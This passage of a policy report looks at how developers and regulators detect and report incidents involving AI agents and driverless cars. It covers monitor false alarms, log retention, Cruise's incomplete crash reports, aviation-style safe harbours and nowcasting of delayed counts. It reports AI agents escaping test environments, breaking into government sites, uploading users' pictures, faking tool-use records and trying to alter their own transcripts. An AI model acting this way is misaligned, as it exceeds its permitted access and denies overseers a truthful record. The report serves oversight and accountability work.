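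False alarms are the main ongoing burden of monitoring. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 agent sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, while one session in a million is a real breakout. Staff then receive 100 false alerts a day and one genuine alert every ten days. At 15 minutes each, the false alerts take 25 hours of work a day, and after 1,000 of them staff can easily dismiss the genuine one. A stricter alert threshold reduces this work but misses more breakouts.

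Monitors must also be able to follow what an agent is doing. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach found agents that faked records of their tool use and tried to alter their own transcripts. The problem may grow with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Nolan reports that OpenAI's evaluations found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

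### What users and deployers notice

People who use a system notice failures that no monitor looks for, but most of them never file a complaint. OpenAI has tried to find these unreported failures by looking for conversations in which the user's tone turns negative. It found that these conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain breaches of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Users seemed not to have noticed some of the breaches.

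This reduces the work of a search but doesn't make it thorough. If a tenth of all conversations go badly and those are twice as likely as the rest to contain a breach, searching only them would miss 82% of the breaches. The method is also useless for agents that work without a user, as the ones on the German wiki did.

When another company deploys the model, the provider may not be allowed to see the content it handles. Some business customers insist that OpenAI keep none of their data. For them, OpenAI is testing a system that checks the content automatically and sends the customer the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the category and severity. This protects trade secrets and patients' records, but OpenAI can't investigate unless the customer shares the details. A reporting rule would have to settle whether a provider that has seen only the category and severity counts as aware of the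 incident.

### When the data stop coming

Modern cars send data to their makers over the mobile network, so a maker can learn of a crash within minutes. But a severe crash may destroy the equipment that sends the data. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA in which he and Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out this weakness in Tesla's figures. Tesla acknowledges in its own safety report that poor mobile coverage and damage to a car's communication systems may affect its ability to capture some events. The senators add that Tesla has reportedly received no data from several fatal crashes, a claim for which they rely on an outside analyst. They were campaigning for stricter rules, but Tesla's caveat supports their general argument.

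A company's crash data can be nearly complete and still omit many of the most severe crashes. Suppose a fleet has 950 minor crashes and 50 severe ones a year, and telemetry captures 98% of the minor crashes and 60% of the severe ones. The company would have records of 961 of the 1,000 crashes, or 96%, but would be missing 20 of the 50 severe ones. Severe crashes would make up 3% of its records, compared with 5% of actual crashes.

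The company will usually hear about the crashes its telemetry misses eventually, from the police, a journalist or a lawyer, and under the Standing General Order that counts as notice. But these sources can take weeks or months, while telemetry takes minutes, so the regulator may hear about the most serious crashes last even when the company reports each one as soon as it learns of it.

The definition of a relevant crash can exclude more cases. In its public safety statistics, Tesla counts a crash against its Full Self-Driving software if the software was active in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, the crash is reportable to NHTSA but absent from Tesla's published rate. Markey and Blumenthal point out that the driver may have taken control because the software was behaving dangerously.

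Language-model companies can lose data without noticing. In November 2025 OpenAI split one of its internal services into several smaller ones, set up one of them incorrectly, and so lost part of the audit logs for its API, the service through which other companies use its models. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the volume of logs. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026, about three months later, after customers complained.

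In both cases, the remedy is to treat missing data as a warning. A carmaker could follow up whenever a car stops transmitting while moving and sends nothing for a day, and it could compare its records with those of police and insurers. A model provider could set an alert for any unexplained drop in logging. These checks would produce more false alarms, since cars also lose contact in garages and remote areas, and someone would have to make the follow-up calls.

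### Searching stored logs

When everything else has failed, a provider can search its old records. OpenAI has been searching its 50 petabytes of records since the Hugging Face breach. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company expected the review to take months. The number of groups alerted indicates how much its earlier monitoring missed, although some of the cases may be trivial.

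The review costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, according to a Guardian story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). It also finds incidents slowly. On 29 September OpenAI found that its agents had entered a New South Wales government website in June and taken non-public data on past bushfires. It spent 48 hours checking the facts before telling the state government. OpenAI took only days to report the incident, compared with 29 in the Medicare case, but at least 91 days to notice it. A regulator that sorted such cases by report date would conclude that OpenAI's agents misbehaved most in the autumn, although much of the activity dated from May and June.

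The search is also limited to what the company thinks to look for, and it can raise new privacy questions. OpenAI found 53 cases in which agents had uploaded ChatGPT users' pictures to outside image-hosting services. It had earlier separated the pictures from the users' accounts (Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*), a sensible precaution that presumably makes it hard to tell the users affected.

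Outsiders who notice an agent's activity often can't tell whose agent it is. Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, saw agents probing several American government sites and could not attribute all of the activity to OpenAI. GovAI therefore recommends that reporting rules require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator. With these in place, the German moderator would have known in June whom to write to.

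### What to keep

A company can reconstruct an incident only from records it kept before it knew the incident had happened. GovAI wants lawmakers to specify which records developers must keep.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of commands, tool use, messages and reasoning | What the agent did, and in what order | Storage, and the much larger expense of reading them |
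| Model version | Whether an update caused the failure; a saved copy allows a rerun | Storing old models and guarding them against theft |
| Inputs, including instructions, files and web pages | Whether the agent misunderstood its task or obeyed a planted command | Privacy of users and of the owners of the data |
| Permissions, including network rules, passwords and active safeguards | Whether the agent broke a limit or nobody had set one | Little storage, but staff must record every change |

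Storing logs costs less than reviewing them. At an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte a month for ordinary cloud storage, 50 petabytes would cost about $1 million a month, a fifteenth of what OpenAI says it spends on the review. Labelling logs better as they are recorded, for instance with the outside sites each agent contacted, would probably save more money than deleting data.

Permissions are easy to record but also easy to neglect. OpenAI has said that some of its models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". Casar asked the company about reports that staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, and wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed or denied them in any document. With a dated record of which safeguards were running, OpenAI could answer him quickly.

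Agents can tamper with their own transcripts, which is a reason to store a second copy where no agent can write. Investigators also need the whole record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the Hugging Face breach, at first from incomplete transcripts and then from a fuller set. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, says that OpenAI shared over 1,000 unredacted transcripts. The team needed AI to analyse that much text and could not rule out errors. Its access covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the German wiki and the first escape in May.

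The cases also suggest that companies should keep records for a year. OpenAI noticed the Medicare break-in after 54 days, the New South Wales one after at least 91, and a file that a model had uploaded in October 2025 after about seven months. If it had deleted its logs after 90 days, it could have investigated only the first. Once a company suspects an incident, it should stop deleting the related records until the investigation is over.

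## Giving people reasons and ways to report

A company that has noticed a failure and kept the records still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Lawmakers can encourage reporting by fining companies that don't report failures or by protecting companies that do. They can also make it easier for outsiders to report a failure, which makes it riskier for the company to stay silent.

### Why companies wait

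Uncertainty about the facts and fear of lawsuits make companies slow to report incidents and can stop them from reporting at all. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that reporting could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, replied that reporting lowers the legal risk, because a company that learned from incidents and made improvements has evidence that it acted reasonably. That argument would help only companies that repaired the fault, since a report of a fault left unrepaired would strengthen the plaintiff's case.

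Reporting can also make a careful company look worse than its rivals. Suppose one company has 10 incidents a year and reports all of them, while another has 30 and reports one in five. The public record would show 10 incidents for the safer company and 6 for the more dangerous one. McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, people will blame the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one caused. Careful companies therefore have a reason to want a reporting requirement that applies to every company.

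### What fines can do

| Rule | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Standing General Order | A daily fine, because each day without a proper report is a separate violation |

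A fine gives a company a financial reason to report only if it makes silence more expensive than reporting. As a rough example, suppose reporting a failure would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If it stays quiet, there is a 20% chance that the failure comes out anyway and it pays the $10 million plus the fine. Silence costs 20% of that total on average, so reporting is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $40 million. With a $1 million fine, the chance of exposure would have to be above about 91%.

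The EU's percentage-based maximum fine works better in theory. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which would make reporting the cheaper choice even if the chance of exposure were only 2%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the calculation assumes that a company weighs its options calmly, which Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, apparently did not do.

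### Cruise's missing sentence

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

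Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. In a videoconference with NHTSA that morning, Cruise staff described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the relevant part from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

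Cruise filed its written report that afternoon, within the one-day limit. The form calls for a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's account ended when the car first stopped. So did the account in its ten-day report of 11 October. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, no Cruise report described the dragging until 3 November, a month after the first one. Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on 3 October, and NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching video it had requested.

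Cruise met the reporting deadlines, but its written reports described only a car that braked for a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. One more sentence would have disclosed that the car moved again after it stopped, which was the failure Cruise fixed that November in a recall of all 950 of its cars.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, says the footage it saw on 3 October ended at the first stop. The California DMV (2023) learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise played or tried to play the full video at its briefings, intending to let it "speak for itself", but that connection problems in three meetings probably kept officials from seeing it properly.

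| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of its permits to run cars without a driver |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of closer oversight |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

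The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it went without giving a full account (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. The commission called the fine the maximum, but its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) also listed a power to fine up to $100,000 per offence and to treat each day as a separate offence. On that basis, the fine for 15 days could have reached $1.5 million.

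The three payments add up to about $2.1 million. Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage. It stopped driving nationwide, and its chief executive, two other senior executives and nine more staff left. In December 2024 GM (2024) stopped funding its robotaxi work, citing the time and resources it would need. But not all of this can be attributed to the reports, because the grounds listed in the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) include both misrepresentation and a finding that the cars were not safe.

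Accounts of Cruise's motive differ. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to officials, and a fixation on correcting early news stories that the Cruise car had caused the crash. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That admission should probably carry more weight, because the law firm was working for Cruise and relied on the evidence it had at the time. The commission avoided the question because its rule on misleading officials covers omitting essential facts, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Such a rule is easier to enforce and gives a company a reason to check its own reports for gaps.

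NHTSA's settlement with Cruise also required information that the Standing General Order does not collect. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report its mileage by ZIP code, its software updates, and the traffic violations its cars committed, including those that did not result in a ticket.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

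The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received well over a million reports since then.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name and the date as proof of filing, and warn the FAA and the industry of urgent hazards.

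FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except for reports about accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension when all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no accident or crime and did not show that the person is unfit to fly;
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years;
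- the person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have become aware.

The phrase "should have become aware" prevents people from extending the deadline by not looking, which most of the AI deadlines allow. The ten-day limit also gives the reporter a reason to hurry, whereas under the AI laws a company gains nothing by reporting on day two instead of day 14.

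The number of reports shows that people use the system, but not how many reports are filed because of the immunity, since many pilots would probably report anyway out of professional habit. NASA also warns that the reports cannot show how common a problem is. Reports about one airport may rise because it has become more dangerous, or because pilots fear enforcement there and want the protection. ASRS is therefore good for finding hazards but much worse for measuring the trends a regulator needs to detect a faulty software update.

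### Safe harbours for AI

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets set conditions. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for AI developers that report early and candidly. In January 2025, an Indian government subcommittee on AI governance proposed a national incident database that officials would not use to punish those who report. Wei and Heim looked at nine industries and found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the threat of fines deters people from reporting voluntarily to the agency that imposes them. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

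Separating reporting from enforcement requires sending reports to a body that cannot punish. Many countries already have such bodies, somewhat by accident. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every body set up to evaluate AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its findings. They present this as a weakness, and it is one for enforcement, but pilots trust NASA in large part because it cannot punish them.

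The protection also has to address the costs companies fear. Companies given a waiver of fines could still be sued, and lawsuits made up most of the $10 million in the earlier calculation. The waiver would mainly help a company that discovers an old failure and would have to admit a missed deadline to report it. Lawmakers could bar courts from using the report itself as evidence while leaving the logs and other underlying facts open to victims. US law does something similar for the accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate. If this halved the cost of reporting to $5 million, while a company caught hiding the failure still faced the full $10 million and a $1 million fine, reporting would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure was above 45%, instead of 91%.

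Critics object that immunity shields negligence. ASRS addresses this by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate acts, and by the same standard Cruise would have received no protection for a crash that seriously injured someone. But ASRS protects individuals, and the comparison with companies is weaker because managers and shareholders seldom share the danger their product creates, whereas a pilot who makes a mistake is usually on the plane. A developer could also release a carelessly built agent, report each close call within ten days, and rely on the immunity to keep operating it.

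The five-year condition would also work poorly for AI, because a company running thousands of agents might use up its protection in the first week. It would make more sense to protect the first report of a particular weakness and withdraw protection if the same weakness causes another incident after the company has had time to repair it. Someone would then have to decide whether two incidents share a cause, which can be technically difficult. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot seems right, since there is little direct evidence on how AI companies would respond.

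American prosecutors already reward companies for cooperating after an incident. In their agreement with Cruise, they gave the company credit for handing over the results of its internal investigation and some confidential legal documents. But Cruise offered to cooperate only after it learned that the government was investigating, so this kind of credit does little to speed up the first report.

### Reports from outside the company

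Outsiders raise the chance that a hidden failure comes to light. In the earlier calculation, if that chance rises from 20% to 50%, the fine needed to make reporting cheaper than hiding the failure falls from $40 million to $10 million.

People outside the company also supply facts that it lacks. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff reports identified the most new incidents, but reports from patients, families and hospital risk managers also helped. In the FAA's database of wildlife strikes, air traffic staff filed 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that others had also filed.

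Employees are outsiders' best source of information about incidents, but they are also the source over whom companies have the most power. Of the 100 or more people at Cruise who knew about the dragging, none told a regulator, as far as the official accounts show. One texted a colleague that the company's leaders had "failed us". SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it could leave out an engineer who notices a problem by chance.

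Users and the general public also need somewhere to send reports. Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to set up channels for users to report problems, and SB 53 requires California's emergency services office to accept reports from the public. Such channels would also help researchers like those who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki.

Authorities can also learn of incidents from each other, as when another agency told the DMV about the dragging. Some test models themselves. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published an account of 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

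### School buses in Austin

In September 2025 a driverless car from Waymo, Google's sister company, passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch illegal passing (School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

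The footage showed that Waymo cars had been passing stopped buses since the first week of term in August. On 5 November Waymo wrote to the district that it had updated its software to fix the problem. In a reply on 20 November, which NHTSA later published, the district said it had counted 19 illegal passes, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

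Waymo refused, and on 5 December it announced a recall and said that its recent software fixes were sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). It notified NHTSA on 10 December that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had installed the new software between 5 and 17 November, according to The Washington Times (2025), but Austin school officials reported at least three illegal school bus passes after that. By the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, the district had recorded 23 passes, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Education Week (2026)).

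A duty to report crashes would have captured none of these events, because the cars hit nobody. By the definitions used here, the pass with a student still in the road was a near miss. A duty like the one in Cruise's settlement, which covered traffic violations that nobody had ticketed, might have led Waymo to report the passes to NHTSA, but only if the company noticed them. If a car's software fails to recognise that it must stop for a bus, its logs may show an ordinary drive. The cameras on the buses recorded the passes without relying on the car's software.

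The district's records also allow a rough check of whether the update worked. Austin counted four more passes between 20 November and 23 January, a period with about six weeks of school. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, there would have been about nine. If the update had changed nothing and Waymo's cars met buses as often as before, the chance of four or fewer passes would be only about 5%. The update probably reduced the passes, but it did not stop them.

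Waymo claimed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect, but the Austin counts are not enough to test that claim. The cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, or nearly 200 a week during term, so Waymo's cars accounted for less than 1% of them in the autumn. Whether that is good depends on how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus, which Waymo could work out but the district could not.

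### Combining the channels

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public, including journalists and watchdogs, because each kind alone leaves gaps. In American health care, for example, reliance on voluntary reporting led to unreported incidents and data that analysts could not compare. If companies report 60% of incidents and outsiders independently report 30%, together they cover 72%. The gain is smaller if outsiders mostly see events that companies report anyway, and larger if they see what companies miss, as in Austin.

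People who favour a hybrid system disagree about near misses. Jeanmarie would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, but leave near misses to voluntary reporting. GovAI would make near-miss reports mandatory too. The right choice probably depends on who else can see the event. A fine for not reporting is a credible threat when a camera, a victim or another agency may reveal the failure. But when a firewall stops an agent from escaping its test environment, only the developer knows. The chance of exposure is then close to zero, so a modest fine has almost no effect, and protecting those who report is likely to produce more reports than a fine would.

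Public reports take work to sort. By September 2023 the AI Incident Database had 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, or about five per incident, so an official who judged danger by the number of reports would have been measuring publicity. The other large public collection, AIAAIC, classifies harm differently, so researchers cannot easily combine the two. Dixon and Frase propose that every channel collect a minimum set of information, which would also make duplicates easier to match.

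Companies could also use a protected voluntary channel for embarrassing cases. If a developer could confidentially report an injury there that it was legally required to report, and then claim it had met that requirement, the mandatory system would lose its most important reports. Lawmakers would have to state that a voluntary report never replaces a mandatory one.

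## Reading counts that are still incomplete

A chart of incidents by month tends to show a decline in the most recent months, because some reports of those incidents have not arrived yet. Statisticians call this right truncation. The dip fills in as late reports arrive, but by then the newest months show a dip of their own, so an official who takes the chart at face value sees progress every time. Economists had the same problem with their own figures and called it "backfill bias", a term that disease trackers later adopted, according to *Near real-time surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic with incomplete data*.

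Governments have based large decisions on incomplete counts. In November 2021 Germany made its seven-day rate of Covid hospital cases a central measure of pandemic policy, and for a time thresholds on that rate determined how strict the restrictions had to be. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* explains why the recent values were far too low. Officials counted each patient under the date on which the local health authority registered the infection. A patient registered on 1 December and admitted to hospital on the 15th was therefore added to the figure for early December at least two weeks later, once the hospital's report had arrived.

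### The reporting triangle

Epidemiologists correct for incomplete counts with a reporting triangle, a table that sorts reports by the month of the event and by how long each report took to arrive. Insurers use similar tables for accidents that customers have not yet claimed for. The invented example below is set at the end of June and assumes that every crash report arrives within three months.

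| Month of crash | Same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Reports so far | Estimated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| February | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| March | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| April | 3 | 1 | 4 | – | 8 | 10 |
| May | 2 | 3 | – | – | 5 | 10 |
| June | 3 | – | – | – | 3 | 10 |

The dashes mark reports that nobody can have received yet. Reports so far fall from 10 in March to 3 in June, which looks like a large improvement. But of the 30 crashes from January to March, the company reported 9 in the month of the crash, 6 a month later, 9 two months later and 6 three months later. F is therefore 0.3 at the end of the month of the crash, 0.5 a month after that, and 0.8 a month later again. A nowcast, which is an estimate of how many events have already happened, divides the reports received by the share that should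 have arrived by now:

events so far ≈ reports received ÷ F(age)

The estimate is 8 ÷ 0.8 for April, 5 ÷ 0.5 for May and 3 ÷ 0.3 for June. All three equal 10, so the crash rate has not changed.

F has to come from complete months, because the newest months can only contribute quick reports. If the regulator used all 46 reports on file, F would be too high, since 17 of them, or 37%, arrived in the month of the crash. The estimate for June would then be 8 crashes instead of 10. Insurers avoid this bias without discarding the incomplete months. Their chain-ladder method compares each column with the next, using every month that has both, and here it would put June at about 10.8.

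The table also needs enough columns. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) recommends a maximum delay long enough to cover nearly all reports. Cases with longer delays should be dropped, because entering them at the maximum delay would bias the result.

### Why the range is so wide

The June estimate of 10 crashes is based on three reports, and one more would raise it to 13. The count could easily have been one or six by chance. If reports arrive independently, three in a month are consistent, at the 95% level, with an average of 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing both ends by June's F of 0.3 gives a range of roughly 2 to 29 crashes. May has more reports and a higher F, but its range is still roughly 3 to 23.

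Dividing the count by F corrects its level but adds no information. The relative width of the range is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of reports received. With the same F, a much larger fleet with 300 reports at the end of June would have an estimate of 1,000 crashes and a range of about 890 to 1,120.

These ranges also assume that the regulator knows F exactly. In the example, the regulator estimated F as 0.3 from 9 crashes out of 30, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 15% to 49%. Because of that uncertainty alone, the June estimate could be anywhere from 6 to 20.

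The method can fail completely when counts are very small. A fleet that averages four crashes a month has a 30% chance of having no reports on file at the end of the month. Zero divided by any F is zero, so the nowcast would be zero crashes, although having no reports is compatible with an average of up to 12 crashes a month.

### When reporting slows down or speeds up

The nowcast is correct only while the company keeps reporting at its usual speed. Suppose the faulty update from the earlier example raises the crash rate from four a month to eight, and at the same time the company's reports start arriving more slowly, with only 10% arriving in the month of the crash instead of 30%. Nobody tells the regulator, so it keeps dividing by 0.3.

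| Situation | True crashes | True F | Expected reports | Nowcast with F = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Fault | 8 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Fault and slower reports | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| No fault, faster reports | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 8 |

Crashes have doubled, but the regulator's estimate has fallen by a third, so the fault looks like an improvement. In general, the nowcast equals the true number times the true F, divided by the assumed F. A data-collection problem like the one Tesla described could therefore hide a fault of the same size. In the last row the error runs the other way, and a safe company that starts reporting promptly looks as dangerous as one with a faulty update.

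### What epidemiologists' models add

The simple nowcast treats each month on its own. Health agencies use statistical models that also draw on neighbouring months and places and allow delays to change. Most are Bayesian, meaning they start from a range of plausible values and narrow it as data arrive. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021), which used Covid deaths, describes a common form that combines a hidden level for each week with a probability for each length of delay. Once both are fitted to the filled cells of the triangle, the model can predict the empty ones.

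*Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* obtains a range by repeatedly drawing a plausible set of values from the fitted model and simulating a number for every empty cell. The method also re-estimates earlier weeks, which matters to anyone looking for a sudden rise, because last month's count is incomplete too.

McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, criticise nowcasts that ignore the link between past and future cases. Infections cause later infections, so last week's number is a good guide to this week's. Crash counts are linked in a similar way because the same software is usually on the road from one month to the next, but the link lasts only until somebody changes the software.

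Using a fleet's history to estimate its latest crash count can hide a sudden change in the crash rate, which is the change a regulator cares about. Suppose a fleet averages four crashes a month, and 30% of a month's crashes are reported by the end of that month. If three reports have arrived by then, those reports alone suggest 10 crashes, with a 95% range of 2 to 29. A simple Bayesian model that gives the fleet's history the weight of three complete months, or 12 crashes, estimates (12 + 3) ÷ (3 + 0.3), or about 4.5 crashes, with a range of 2.5 to 7.1. But if a faulty update has just doubled the rate to eight, the narrower range excludes the true rate. A regulator could restart the model at each software release and accept the wide range for the first few months.

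Hierarchical models help estimate reporting delays for companies with too few reports to estimate them from their own records. Suppose a small company has had ten crashes and reported only one of them in the same month, while the industry average is 30%. Its own record gives an F of 0.1, so three new reports would imply 30 crashes. A hierarchical model might give the industry average the weight of 20 crashes, which raises F to about 0.23 and lowers the estimate to 13. As the company's record grows, its own history counts for more. *A Bayesian spatio-temporal nowcasting model for public health decision-making and surveillance* (2021) linked Covid counts in Ohio's counties in a related way. The drawback is that the model underestimates crashes at a company that really is slower than its competitors to report, at least at first.

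Some models also let F change over time. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) estimates delays from recent data only, so they reflect current practice rather than the whole outbreak. *Generative Bayesian modeling* lets delays drift from week to week and allows for differences between weekdays. A shorter window of data adapts faster but contains fewer reports, and the best length has to be found by testing.

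New York City's health department ran such a test on its Covid cases from March to May 2020, using McGough and colleagues' method. According to *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City*, a two-week window gave smaller errors than a three-week one, and the two-week window's 95% ranges contained the true number more often. It also helped to let counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows.

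Accuracy depends heavily on the number of cases. For weekly dengue cases in Bangkok's districts in 2010, *Bayesian spatiotemporal modeling with sliding windows to correct reporting delays* reports an average accuracy of 71%, with 80% in the high season and 59% in the low season. AI incident counts are closer to those of the low season. New York's median delay was also two days, so its model had far less missing data to estimate than a model of crash reports that take months to arrive.

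A regulator can check the accuracy of its nowcasts by saving each one and comparing it with the complete count, though it may have to wait a long time for that count. For German hospital cases, a public project collected nowcasts made by different methods, and Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, combined them by taking the mean and the median. *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts* evaluated the nowcasts for the period up to April 2022, using data from February 2024 as the true values.

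### Problems in the crash files

Anyone can build a rough reporting triangle from the crash data that NHTSA publishes under the Standing General Order. The files give the month of each crash and the month the company reported it. NHTSA's computer records the reporting month, so the company can't enter an earlier one, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025). But NHTSA withholds the day, so a report filed on 1 June for a crash on 31 May appears to be a month late, while one filed on 31 May for a crash on 1 May appears to be prompt. The data also reach the public late. For example, the June 2025 release contained reports received up to the middle of May. Outsiders also can't sort crashes by software version when NHTSA keeps the version confidential at a company's request.

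Duplicates inflate the counts. A company may send a first report and several updates, and the manufacturer, the software developer and the operator may each report the same crash. NHTSA has called the number of reports "not a meaningful safety metric". It now gives reports of the same crash a shared code, but its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the code may be missing or wrong when, for example, the vehicle's identification number is missing.

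Removing duplicates still leaves many records that don't belong in a comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund, used the data to compare highly automated cars with human drivers. IIHS (2026) told NHTSA that it had excluded 25% of the unique records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. Of the remaining crashes, 78% were milder than the crashes people normally report to the police, so only about one unique record in six was comparable.

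News reports cause the same distortion on a larger scale. Abraham and colleagues found more than seven reports for each autonomous-vehicle incident they studied. The variance in their counts was very high, but it fell to 1.2 times the mean when they counted each incident once, by the date it happened, so most of the apparent variation came from press coverage. A regulator that counts distinct incidents by date can set its alarm threshold much lower.

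For AI agents, nobody has settled what counts as a distinct event. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 posts on the German wiki, which could count as one incident, one per agent, or thousands. The European Commission's report template asks for a start date, an end date and a detection date but defines none of them, so the end could be when the company repaired the system or when the harm stopped. A triangle needs a clear start date. It would also be useful to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, as Sidhu and colleagues mention.

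Changes in reporting rules can look like changes in safety. Since 16 June 2025, companies no longer have to report most minor crashes in which another vehicle hit an automated car and the damage was probably $1,000 or less, so the number of reports should fall even if the cars drive as before. To compare the two periods, an analyst would have to apply the new rule to the old reports, which works only where those reports give enough detail about the damage. The amended order also ended the monthly notice that a company had nothing to report, so when a company files nothing for a month, an analyst can no longer tell whether it had no crashes or forgot to file.

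Severe and minor crashes also need separate triangles because their reporting deadlines differ. Reports of minor crashes are due on the 15th of the month after notice, so a company that learns of one on 1 June has 44 days to report it. If the mix of severe and minor crashes changes, a single F for both will be wrong, even if the reporting delays for each kind stay the same.

### Missing exposure

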